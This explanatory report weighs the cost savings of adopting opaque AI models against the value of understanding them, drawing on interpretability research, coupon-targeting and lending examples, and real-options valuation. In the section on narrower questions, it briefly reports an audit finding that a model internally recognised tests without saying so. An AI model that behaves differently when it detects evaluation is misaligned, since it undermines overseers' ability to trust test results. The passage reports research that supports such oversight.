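# When Cost Savings Outweigh Understanding in Adopting Opaque AI Outputs

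## What does it mean to use an AI output that nobody can explain?

An opaque AI output is a model, decision, program or design whose users cannot say why it takes the form it does or when it will fail. Organizations adopt opaque outputs because they work better, or cost less, than what came before. For example, a lender might judge loan applications with a scorecard, a short table that awards points for income, time in the same job and a clean repayment record. Its data team trains a neural network on past loans. Tested on other loans with known outcomes, the network identifies borrowers who defaulted more accurately than the scorecard does, but no employee can say why. The lender could switch immediately and start losing less money on bad loans, or it could keep the scorecard while people study how the network reaches its decisions.

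A trading firm faces the same choice when its software finds a profitable pattern that no trader can explain. A software company faces it too when its coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs on its own, delivers working code that no engineer has read.

### Where opacity comes from

An AI output may go unexplained because it is too complex to follow, because the vendor keeps secret how it was produced, or because nobody has taken the time to study it. Money or a request can solve the last two problems, but not the first.

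Sometimes nobody can explain an output because of neglect. An AI agent writes four hundred lines of code, the tests pass, and the team ships them without reading them, though any engineer on the team could understand the code in an afternoon. Other outputs go unexplained because of secrecy. A lender that buys a credit score from a vendor may be using a formula short enough to fit on one page, which the vendor guards as a trade secret. The lender can ask for the formula, make disclosure a condition of the contract, or buy from someone else.

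The lender that trained its own network has no such remedy, because it already has every number in the model. A neural network consists of many units, called neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function. Training adjusts the weights, of which there may be billions, until the network's outputs fit the data. Programmers can't explain the weights because they didn't choose them. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, which the AI developer published in October 2023, explains that researchers know the arithmetic of a trained network exactly but don't know why it produces the behavior they observe.

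The causes of opacity often overlap. A lender may pay a vendor to disclose how its secret score works, then find that the score comes from a network with millions of weights, which is too complex to explain. The lender should ask what kind of model the vendor uses before paying for disclosure.

### Understanding and verification

Understanding an output here means knowing how it works well enough to predict how it will behave in untested conditions. This doesn't require knowing what every neuron does, but it does require more than knowing that the output has worked so far. Verifying an output means checking that it meets a stated requirement, whether or not anyone understands it. The lender verifies its network by running it on loans from two years ago and counting the defaults the network would have caught. This test is cheap and provides good evidence, but it covers only the economy of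 those years and the applicants the lender accepted, since the lender never learned whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

People can rigorously verify an AI output that they barely understand. Landymore (2026) reported in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense* that two weeks after OpenAI released a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, mathematicians were still trying to unpack it. A lender has no theorem to check, and it needs its network to keep predicting well next year, for borrowers and at interest rates that are not in the lender's records.

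Understanding helps most when conditions change. Suppose the network learned, from years of low interest rates, that people with several open credit lines are safe borrowers, and suppose they were safe because they could always refinance. Staff who knew this would expect trouble as soon as rates rose, while those who knew only the network's test score would find out when borrowers defaulted, perhaps a year after making the loans.

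Understanding a model also makes repairs quicker and shows whether they worked. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined "unlearning", extra training meant to make a language model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who tested the model only by asking it questions would have seen its accuracy fall and concluded that the repair had worked. Shone and Dunlap looked at individual neurons to see how the methods lowered its accuracy.

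An organization also owes some people an explanation of its decisions. American law entitles a rejected loan applicant to the main reasons for the decision, and a court may ask for them years later. Knowing how a model works is also useful beyond the model itself. If the lender's staff discover that the network relies more on how regularly applicants are paid than on how much, they can use this to set prices or design a new loan. They might even add pay regularity to the old scorecard and get part of the improvement without the network.

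### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

A lender that wants reasons can build an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. With the scorecard, for example, anyone can add up the points and see where an applicant fell short. The lender may give up some profit if the best interpretable model predicts less accurately than the network. Alternatively, it can keep the network and use a second method to produce a post-hoc explanation, an approximate account of the network's decisions made after the network is built. A common kind, feature attribution, estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. It might attribute most of a rejection to the applicant's short time in the current job.

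Unlike the scorecard's points, which are the calculation itself, an attribution is a claim about a calculation, and it can sound sensible and still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for the false positives they produce. Similarly, feature attribution and several more elaborate techniques can generate plausible explanations of a network that has random weights and has learned nothing.

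Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is and test it against specific alternatives. A lender could do a rough version of this at little cost by running its explanation method on an untrained copy of the network. If the reasons it produces for the copy look as convincing as those for the real network, the lender should not print the method's reasons in a letter to a customer.

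### How far researchers can explain a neural network

Interpretability researchers try to work out the mechanism inside the network as well as explain individual decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for this work in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He called the present lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" and set a goal of something like an MRI scan for AI models. He argued that nobody can stop the technology's progress, but that people can still choose the order in which they build things and how they release them.

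For years the main obstacle to explaining neural networks was that single neurons seemed to do several unrelated jobs. In the standard example, a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers explained such cases by superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If that is right, researchers can't understand a network by examining its neurons one at a time. Many therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed concepts into cleaner features, and studied those.

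Work from 2026 has weakened this view considerably. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that plain neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, so the extra network may be unnecessary. In October, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its own evidence. The neuron for cats and cars, for instance, responded to a V shape that both share, according to newsroomamerica.com's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized an MIT Technology Review article.

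In an essay, Cammarata gave rough figures for the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and the researchers did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started estimated that about 1.7% of neurons in the models of that time were interpretable, by its most generous measure. Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things turn out to have developed outward from one starting point. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The essay presents all this as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one job.

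In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) took more careful measurements in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examining both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts are spread across many neurons, and making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, but those neurons mostly represent concepts related to that fact.

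In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons can be used to predict their behavior. AI agents ran experiments on a newer Qwen model and wrote the descriptions. A second model, given only a description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the team replaced a neuron with a simulation based on its description, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron, at the high levels of activity where descriptions work best. This comes close to the definition of understanding given above, since it involves predicting behavior on new inputs, but it covers only one neuron at a time. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

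Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off about the weakest 92% of the activations they studied and raise the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep the increase within that 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, though these make up a smaller share of the total. Between the smallest and largest models in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the count rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 neurons for every token (a word or piece of a word). The count rose much less in some other families, only 1.4-fold in one. Even if each neuron is clear, a person who wants to follow a single step of a large model's work still has a great many neurons to examine.

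The connections between a network's components can also mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studied strong connections, in a single-layer model, between components that never act together on real data. Such connections suggest a function that does not exist, which makes it harder to read a network like a computer program.

Several researchers doubt that the picture has changed much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's mechanism. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% need not conflict, because someone can understand most of a model's parts without understanding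 what they do together.

### What a company still cannot find out

Even with a good description of a neuron, the lender does not know how often its network will be wrong about borrowers after interest rates rise. To find out, someone would have to trace how the neurons combine to produce a decision, use that to predict what the network will do with borrowers unlike those in the data, and then check the prediction. The 2026 results also come from language and image models, and they may not hold for a network trained on tables of incomes and repayments. Some companies cannot apply the methods at all, because switching neurons off requires access to the weights, which a customer who rents a model from a vendor usually lacks. Secrecy can therefore keep a company from even starting to work through a model's complexity.

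Narrower questions about a model are easier to answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe another model's internal activity in words and a third to reconstruct the activity from those words alone. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's internal activity marked a situation as a test but its written answer gave no hint of this. This matters to a buyer who relies on testing, because a model that can tell tests from ordinary use may behave differently in the two. However, the training does not directly reward truthful explanations, and the team had to confirm its findings by other methods.

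For some purposes, the more readable tool is the weaker one. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors in altered models. At detecting harmful text, the neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A company that needs only a filter would do better to train a classifier.

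Two leading interpretability research teams have turned away from complete explanation. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic, toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. If a lender postpones using its network until somebody can explain it completely, nobody knows how long it will have to wait. But it can reasonably wait for the answer to a specific question, such as whether the network depends on borrowers being able to refinance.

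Even that wait costs money. Each month on the old scorecard, the lender makes some loans that it would have refused using the network and turns away some customers who would have repaid. It can estimate this cost from its own records. The benefit of waiting is harder to estimate because it depends on how likely the network is to have a serious fault, how likely the study is to find it, and how much the lender would lose before noticing the fault in ordinary use. Waiting is worthwhile when the losses the lender can expect to avoid by knowing more exceed the savings it gives up plus the cost of the study.

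## How much does it cost to insist on a model people can follow?

A lender that does not want to wait for someone to explain its network can instead use the best model its staff can follow. The profit it gives up by doing so is the cost of explanation. If that cost is large, the lender has a reason to adopt the network first and study it later.

### A coupon policy in one sentence

The most direct measurement comes from a store that sold mostly electronics. In an experiment before December 2003, the store gave each of 176,961 households a 50% chance of being mailed a coupon for $10 off its next purchase, then recorded what every household spent in December. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) used these records to compare ways of choosing who should get a coupon.

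Zhang assumed that the store keeps 45 cents of each dollar of sales and pays 37 cents to mail a coupon. Mailing one is profitable if it raises the customer's expected spending by more than about 82 cents (0.37/0.45). Zhang fitted several models to 80% of the households, using about 150 facts about their past purchases, and tested them on the other 20%. The store had never used any of the resulting mailing policies, so Zhang scored each one on the households that the experiment happened to treat as the policy would have, and counted each of them twice to make up for the rest.

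The best opaque model was a neural network that learned directly from profits whom to mail. Zhang compared it with a policy that had to fit in one sentence, short enough for a sales clerk to say aloud. The winning one-sentence policy was to mail customers who bought a lot (at least two items) at Christmas over the past two years and did not spend heavily ($200 or more) in spring, or who spent only a little during last year's holiday promotion.

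With fifty variables, each split into three categories, a computer would have to check 243 million three-clause sentences to find the best one. Zhang instead found the best single clause, kept it, then added the best second clause and then the best third, which takes about 5,400 checks. This shortcut can miss the best sentence, so the true cost of explanation may be lower than the estimate.

| Way of choosing customers | Profit per customer | Standard error |
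|---|---|---|
| Neural network that learns whom to mail | $3.03 | $0.24 |
| Neural network that first estimates the coupon's effect | $2.92 | $0.28 |
| Three-clause sentence | $2.80 | $0.27 |
| Causal forest (an average of many decision trees) | $2.78 | $0.26 |
| Lasso (a linear formula with few terms) | $2.70 | $0.27 |
| Mailing everyone | $2.42 | $0.23 |

The sentence earned 23 cents (7.5%) less per customer than the best network, but 38 cents more than mailing everyone. It did about as well as the causal forest, a common choice among researchers, so a store that would otherwise have used the forest could switch at little or no loss. The cost of insisting on a model people can follow therefore depends on how good an opaque model the company could build instead.

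The 23-cent gap is also uncertain, because the standard errors are about as large as the gap itself. The true cost could be zero or twice the estimate. On the households used for training, the gap was $1.09, nearly five times as large, because the network had partly fit noise in the data. A company that compares its models on their training data will greatly overestimate the cost of using one that people can follow.

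Zhang suggests that the sentence did well because these customers responded to coupons in much the same way, and expects opaque models to outperform it when customers vary more or the data set is larger. Only 3.6% of the households bought anything that December, so the network had little to learn from. A modern online store has much more data about its customers, so insisting on a model people can follow could cost it more.

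### Learning the rule from data or from the network

Zhang shows why a company that already has a good network will usually get a better sentence by starting again from the sales records than by simplifying the network into one.

Zhang simplifies the network by looking for the sentence that disagrees with it least, weighting each disagreement by the profit at stake. Suppose the network wrongly leaves out a group of customers who respond well to coupons. A sentence that includes them would earn more, but this method would penalize it for disagreeing with the network. A search for the most profitable sentence would favor including them.

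The direct method finds the most profitable sentence of a given length, so no other method can find a better one in the same data. Copying is sure to do as well only if the network's choice for every customer is at least as profitable as any sentence's. A network that has learned chance patterns in the data will not meet that condition.

This guarantee assumes a complete search and does not extend to new customers. In the test on the remaining households, the direct sentence earned $2.80 per customer and the copied one $2.59. Zhang puts the copied sentence's cost of explanation at 53 cents, although the profits given, $3.03 and $2.59, differ by only 44 cents. The comparison between the two sentences somewhat favors the direct method, which used all of the training data, while the copying method used half to train a network and half to simplify it.

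### Explaining or risking a fine

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people certain rights to information about automated decisions. Zhang asks whether a store would rather explain its coupons or risk a fine, which can reach €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is larger.

Suppose the store has 10 million customers. Using the sentence costs it 23 cents per customer, or $2.3 million, in the month of the promotion. Zhang assumes a €20 million fine with a 10% chance of enforcement and treats a euro as a dollar, so the expected penalty is $2 million. On these figures the store would make $300,000 more by keeping the network and risking the fine.

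The store should comply instead if explanation costs less than 20 cents per customer, only 3 cents below an estimate that could easily be off by 25. The period covered by the 10% chance of a fine matters even more, but Zhang doesn't give one. The store would lose the $2.3 million every time it ran such a promotion, or $27.6 million over a year of monthly promotions. If it could be fined only once a year, even a certain fine would cost it less than complying. But the $27.6 million assumes that a promotion in March works as well as one before Christmas.

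The legal premise is doubtful too. Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and a $10 coupon probably has no such effect. Lawyers also disagree about how far the law requires explanations. Zhang said in an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* that firms should comply with the law, and that regulators could use such calculations to set fines and enforcement rates.

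The calculation also leaves out what a store might gain from explaining its policy. Zhang writes the full comparison as profit, minus expected penalties, plus long-term benefits, but has no data on the long-term benefits. Clerks can learn a one-sentence policy and repeat it to customers, and managers can check it for unfair treatment. Competitors can also read it and learn which customers are profitable. An article from the BCG Henderson Institute gives an example of what can go wrong when a company can't explain a decision. In 2019 Apple's credit card business offered a woman one twentieth of her husband's credit limit, and its representatives reportedly told her, "I don't know why, but I swear we're not discriminating."

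### When a simple model is just as accurate

Some researchers doubt that there is usually any loss. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that complex models often have no significant advantage on structured data (tables with meaningful columns, such as income or age). Many people assume an advantage, so they never try to build a simple model.

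Rudin draws partly on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, whose records went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading the results, because doing so exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about where the data came from. After several rounds of corrections, the most accurate models were simple. A comparison on fixed data, like the one with coupons, doesn't measure the gain from such corrections.

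Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, but on data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had similar error rates. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and anyone with more than three prior offenses. Because the COMPAS form is so long, more than half of the forms will contain an error if clerks mistype 1% of the entries.

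COMPAS, however, is a weak test of whether complexity improves prediction. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin notes that people could probably follow it if the vendor published it. The example shows that a court can replace a secret formula with a free one. Rudin's claim about complexity rests more on studies in which interpretable models predicted new arrests about as well as standard machine-learning methods did.

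A computer finds such rule lists by minimizing the share of cases the model gets wrong plus λ times the number of rules. The analyst chooses λ, the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the computer adds a rule only if it removes errors in at least 1% of the training cases. An organization can thus decide in advance how much accuracy it would give up for a shorter model. For the Florida data, the search found the best possible list in under a minute, though such searches can be very slow in principle.

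The coupon results suggest why a good simple model so often exists. The network and the one-sentence policy earned similar profits and each picked out about 18% of customers for a mailing, but only about a third of the customers on the one-sentence policy's list were also on the network's. When many models perform about equally well, there is a fair chance that people can follow one of them. This is most likely when the outcome depends largely on things that are not in the data, as a new arrest or a December shopping trip does, because then no model can be very accurate.

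A more accurate model may not be more profitable. *Customer Choice Models versus Machine Learning Finding Optimal Product Displays on Alibaba* (2022) reports a field experiment on which products to show each visitor to the Chinese shopping site. A simple formula for how shoppers choose predicted purchases less accurately than Alibaba's machine-learning system, but it earned significantly more revenue per visit. The formula accounts for competition between products, so it could choose a good set to display together.

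A dangerous mistake can also raise a model's test score. In *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) retell the case of a neural network that researchers trained in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients a hospital should admit. The network rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had survived more often, but only because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. This pattern would have improved the network's score on records from the same hospitals, and a simple model without it would have looked less accurate.

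### Images, text and code

Rudin's argument depends on data whose columns mean something. The brightness of one pixel is almost useless for telling whether an X-ray shows a tumor, so nobody can write a useful three-clause rule about pixels. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought large gains in image recognition and that interpretability is harder to define there, but argues that designers can build some forms of it into the network without losing accuracy. A hospital could then see part of what the network does, though a doctor still couldn't follow the whole calculation.

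Text can be even harder, because tasks such as writing a contract or answering a customer's letter have no simple model to compare with. The alternative is a person, so the cost of explanation is the difference between that person's wages and the price of the AI system, adjusted for the quality and speed of their work.

Generated code is different because people may be able to read the program even though they can't explain the model that wrote it. A software company cannot replace its coding agent with a rule list, but it can ask the agent for a simpler program and pay an engineer to study it. This mainly takes engineers' time and delays releases, and the company can limit the work to the parts of the program where a fault would be expensive.

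Even with structured data, interpretable models may not match complex ones, so each case needs checking. Studies of lending and stock returns have found some real advantages for complex models. Rudin suggests two possible laws. The stricter one would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would make organizations that introduce opaque models report how accurate interpretable ones are. Under the stricter law, someone would have to decide what counts as equal. A regulator who ignored the standard errors in the coupon figures would allow the network because it earns about 8% more than the sentence, while one who considered them might forbid it. The milder law avoids that dispute, and it would make an organization estimate how much accuracy it would give up with an interpretable model before adopting an opaque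 one.

Building an interpretable model takes skilled analysts, whom many organizations don't have. Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, their time costs less than a flawed model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar distinction, treating online advertising as a low-stakes use and reserving its objections for decisions in which a single error may be too many. The best measurement of the cost of explanation comes from a decision about coupons, which clearly has low stakes, like advertising, and hardly needs an explanation.

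### What employees do with advice they can follow

The comparisons so far assume that the company follows the model's recommendations. When employees have the final say, an interpretable model can also cost money because they may overrule it more often than an opaque one.

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, tested this at a large fashion company. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. Its employees decide how many of each product to send to each store. They received advice based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales for half of the decisions, and advice from a machine-learning model that used sixteen weeks of sales, promotions and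 holidays for the other half.

The employees accepted the opaque model's advice more often than the simple model's. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves, fewer items sold and lower revenue. To find out why employees overruled it, DeStefano and colleagues conducted 31 interviews with 14 people, ten of whom made the stocking decisions. When the simple model recommended something surprising, employees came up with an explanation for why it was wrong and changed the order. They mistook being able to follow the calculation for understanding what drives sales. They couldn't explain the opaque model's recommendations in this way, so they overruled it less often.

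The employees also knew that respected coworkers had helped develop and test the opaque model, and the interviews suggest that this made them trust it. So we can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference came from opacity. A company might get the same trust by involving those coworkers in building a simple model. The result also depends on the advice being good. If the opaque model had recommended sending too little stock before a holiday, employees who never questioned it would have followed the recommendation.

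People may also overrule an AI system badly for reasons unrelated to whether they understand it. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments on pricing. The first blocked some of the changes that people proposed for 32,000 products in 12 countries. They note that managers at the firm often set uniform prices across markets, which may make the firm perform worse than it would with fully automated pricing. By contrast, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) found in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* that giving a banker the final say did not lower the quality of AI investment advice at a large European savings bank. A lender that switches to a scorecard should record how often its loan officers overrule it and how those loans turn out. Otherwise, the lender may blame the scorecard for losses that came from the overrides.

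### How a duty to explain could hurt customers

Mohammadi and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a law that requires explanations can leave customers worse off, even if explaining costs the company nothing. This happens because the law changes how companies compete.

In the model, two firms sell a product based on AI, such as a loan. A customer's benefit from buying is

θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d

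plus a fixed amount that is the same for both firms. Here q is the product's quality, θ is how much the customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is the loss from a poor explanation. The distance d measures how far the firm's style of explanation is from the one that would suit this customer, and t is how much a mismatch matters. The regulator chooses ξ, the level of explanation, from 0 for none to 1 for full. Each firm pays βq² to provide quality, so β measures how expensive quality is.

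Suppose one lender explains rejections by listing the applicant's weaknesses and another by saying what the applicant would have to change. Each can charge a little more to customers who prefer its style. As ξ rises, both explanations become more complete and the difference in style matters less. At ξ = 1 the last term disappears and the lenders lose that source of profit. They cut prices to attract each other's customers and may no longer earn enough to cover what they spent on quality. If they leave the market, nobody can buy the product, and customers are worse off than with partial explanations.

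If the firms explain in the same style, a stable market exists only when ξ is at most 4/(9βt). The regulator can therefore require at most two thirds of a full explanation when βt is 2/3, but it can require a full one when βt is below 4/9.

Mohammadi and colleagues find that total welfare (the firms' profits plus the customers' benefits) rises as explanations improve, until the required level is so high that the market breaks down. Requiring explanations at the best level generally produces at least as much welfare as letting firms opt out. When βt is small, the two policies produce equal welfare, so a regulator could let firms opt out and avoid the expense of enforcement.

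These results depend on strong assumptions. The market has only two firms, no third enters if they leave, and every customer buys from one of them. Explanations cost nothing, reveal no trade secrets, and don't reduce quality. Mohammadi and colleagues defend the last assumption by citing Rudin, but if explaining did lower quality, as the coupon estimate suggests it might, a mandate would have a further drawback. Competition can also have the opposite effect. In the Mack Institute interview, Zhang argued that rival firms may use accurate opaque models to offer customers better deals, while a monopolist may use the same models to charge each customer as much as possible.

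The model's biggest omission is any use for explanations beyond pleasing customers. Nobody in it uses an explanation to find a fault like the pneumonia network's mistake about asthma, or to challenge a wrongful rejection, so it leaves out much of the value of understanding. The model also applies only to explanations that customers see. If a law required a lender's own staff to understand its network, lenders' explanations to customers would still differ, so the law would not set off this kind of price war.

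## How can the value of waiting be calculated?

A lender whose best simple model performs much worse than its network has to decide whether to use the network now or study it first. Economists call this kind of choice a real option: the right, without the obligation, to make or postpone an investment that is costly to reverse. The idea comes from finance, where a call option lets its holder buy a share later at a price fixed today. The holder can buy at the old price if the share rises, and loses only what the option cost if it falls. *Real Options Analysis*, a critical review of the valuation methods, traces the term to Stewart Myers, who coined it in 1977 for investments in "real" assets such as factories and research projects.

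### Forests and factories

The reasoning is slightly older than the name and began with decisions about land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it when nobody knows how much it will be worth in either state. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

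A small example shows why. Suppose that next year a forest will be worth $10 million if someone builds on it. If nobody does, it will be worth either nothing or $18 million, with equal probability. Preservation is worth $9 million on average, so a planner who looks only at averages builds now and gets $10 million. A planner who waits until the value is known builds in the bad case and preserves in the good one, which gives $10 million half the time and $18 million the other half, or $14 million on average. Waiting has gained $4 million. In general the gain is

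E[max(a, b)] − max(E[a], E[b])

where a and b are the uncertain values of the two choices and E means the average over everything that might happen. The gain is never negative, because a planner who learns something can always ignore it.

Environmental economists call this gain quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision, and lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Companies are most likely to overlook the chance to learn. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. A lender that postpones using its network for a year and assigns nobody to study it bears the cost of the delay but learns very little.

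Pindyck (1990) gives a simple example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no further expense. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%. A firm that builds now can expect sales worth $1,100 in today's money, for a profit of $300, so it should build according to the usual rule taught in business schools. If it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit is $386. It gives up the first year's $100 sale but avoids the case in which it pays $800 for sales worth $600.

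The firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, or if the probability of a price rise is above 88%, because the first year's sale is then worth more than the protection that waiting provides. Pindyck shows that the firm should still wait even if it can insure itself against the price change in a futures market, so the reason for waiting does not depend on fear of risk. Pindyck and Avinash Dixit later developed the theory into a book, *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), which became the standard reference.

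### How much a project must be worth before a firm invests

The widget price changes only once. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved a harder problem, in which a project's value keeps moving up and down at random and the firm can invest whenever it likes. The firm should wait until the value reaches a threshold

V* = I × β/(β − 1)

where I is the cost of the investment, which the firm cannot get back, and V* is the value at which it should invest. The number β depends on how uncertain the project is and how much it costs to wait. Pindyck writes it as

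β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²)

Here r is the risk-free interest rate, and the volatility σ is the typical percentage change in the project's value over a year. The payout rate δ is the finished project's annual income as a share of its value. It is the cost of waiting, because a firm that has not invested does not receive this income.

The threshold V* follows from two requirements. Before it invests, the firm holds an option worth aV^β, where a is a constant. At V*, the option's value must equal what the firm gets by investing, V* − I. The slopes of aV^β and V − I must also be equal there, since otherwise the firm could do better by investing slightly earlier or later. The slope of V − I is 1, so aβV*^(β−1) = 1. Multiplying both sides by V*/β shows that the option is worth V*/β at the threshold. Setting this equal to V* − I gives V* = βI/(β − 1).

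If the interest rate r and the payout rate δ are both 4% and the volatility σ is 20%, then σ² is 0.04. The terms containing r − δ are zero, so β = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2. The firm should therefore wait until the project is worth twice its cost. Under the usual rule, it would invest as soon as the value exceeded the cost.

Other values give very different thresholds:

| Interest rate r | Payout rate δ | Volatility σ | β | Value needed, as a multiple of cost |
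|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4% | 4% | 30% | 1.57 | 2.76 |
| 4% | 8% | 20% | 3.56 | 1.39 |
| 4% | 20% | 20% | 9.22 | 1.12 |

More uncertainty raises the threshold, and a higher payout rate lowers it. The last row is closest to most AI systems. A system that will save money for five years and then become obsolete produces about a fifth of its total savings each year, so a company that waits gives up a lot of savings. On these figures, the company should invest once the system is worth 12% more than it costs. The rule of waiting until an asset is worth double its cost suits long-lived assets that pay out slowly.

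McDonald and Siegel had published the main results in a 1982 working paper, which gives thresholds for projects that lose value while the firm waits. With an interest rate of 2% and a variance (σ²) of 0.02, the threshold is 2.00 times the cost if the project's value is not expected to change, 1.20 times if it is expected to fall by 5% a year, and 1.04 times if it is expected to fall by 25% a year. The value may also drop suddenly to zero, for instance because a rival introduces a better product. In this version of the model, a higher risk of such a drop lowers the threshold in the same way as a higher interest rate.

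Some evidence suggests that companies behave as the theory predicts. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* examined when Canadian copper mines added capacity and how much they added. The theory explained both satisfactorily, while the statistical test rejected the usual rule of investing as soon as value exceeds cost. The lender needs a different calculation because its main uncertainty is whether its network has a serious fault. A mining company can look up the price of copper, but no market reports whether the fault exists. The fault is either already there or not, and the lender's own staff have to find out, which they may fail to do.

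### A system that may have a hidden flaw

Suppose an opaque system would save a company s = $10 million a year for five years. With probability q = 0.1, the system has a hidden flaw that would cause a loss of L = $150 million, net of any savings. The company can postpone deployment for a year to study the system, at a cost of k = $1 million. If there is a flaw, the study finds it with probability d, and the company then drops the system. For simplicity, assume that there is no discounting, that the study never rejects a sound system, and that the company bears the whole loss. If others bore part of the loss, the company would count a smaller L and have less reason to wait.

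A company that deploys now gets five years of savings if the system is sound and the loss if it is not:

(1 − q) × 5s − q × L = 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 150 = $30 million

One that waits gets only four years of savings and pays for the study, but suffers the loss only if the study misses the flaw:

(1 − q) × 4s − q × (1 − d) × L − k

If the study always finds the flaw (d = 1), this comes to 36 − 0 − 1 = $35 million, so the company should wait. If it finds the flaw half the time (d = 0.5), the result is 36 − 7.5 − 1 = $27.5 million, and the company should deploy now. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that waiting wins when

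d × q × L > (1 − q) × s + k

The left side is the loss the study is expected to prevent, and the right side is a year's expected savings plus the cost of the study. In the example, the left side is $15 million times d and the right side is $10 million, so the study must have at least a two-thirds chance of finding the flaw to justify waiting.

Lost savings make up nine tenths of the cost of waiting, and the study's fee matters little by comparison, so a company should be willing to pay a great deal for a faster or more thorough study. Each additional year costs about $10 million, and even a perfect study can prevent only $15 million in expected losses, so it has to finish within about eighteen months to be worthwhile. If a first-year study with d = 0.5 reveals no flaw, the probability of a flaw falls to about 5.3%, and a second year of the same quality would prevent only about $3.95 million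 in expected losses.

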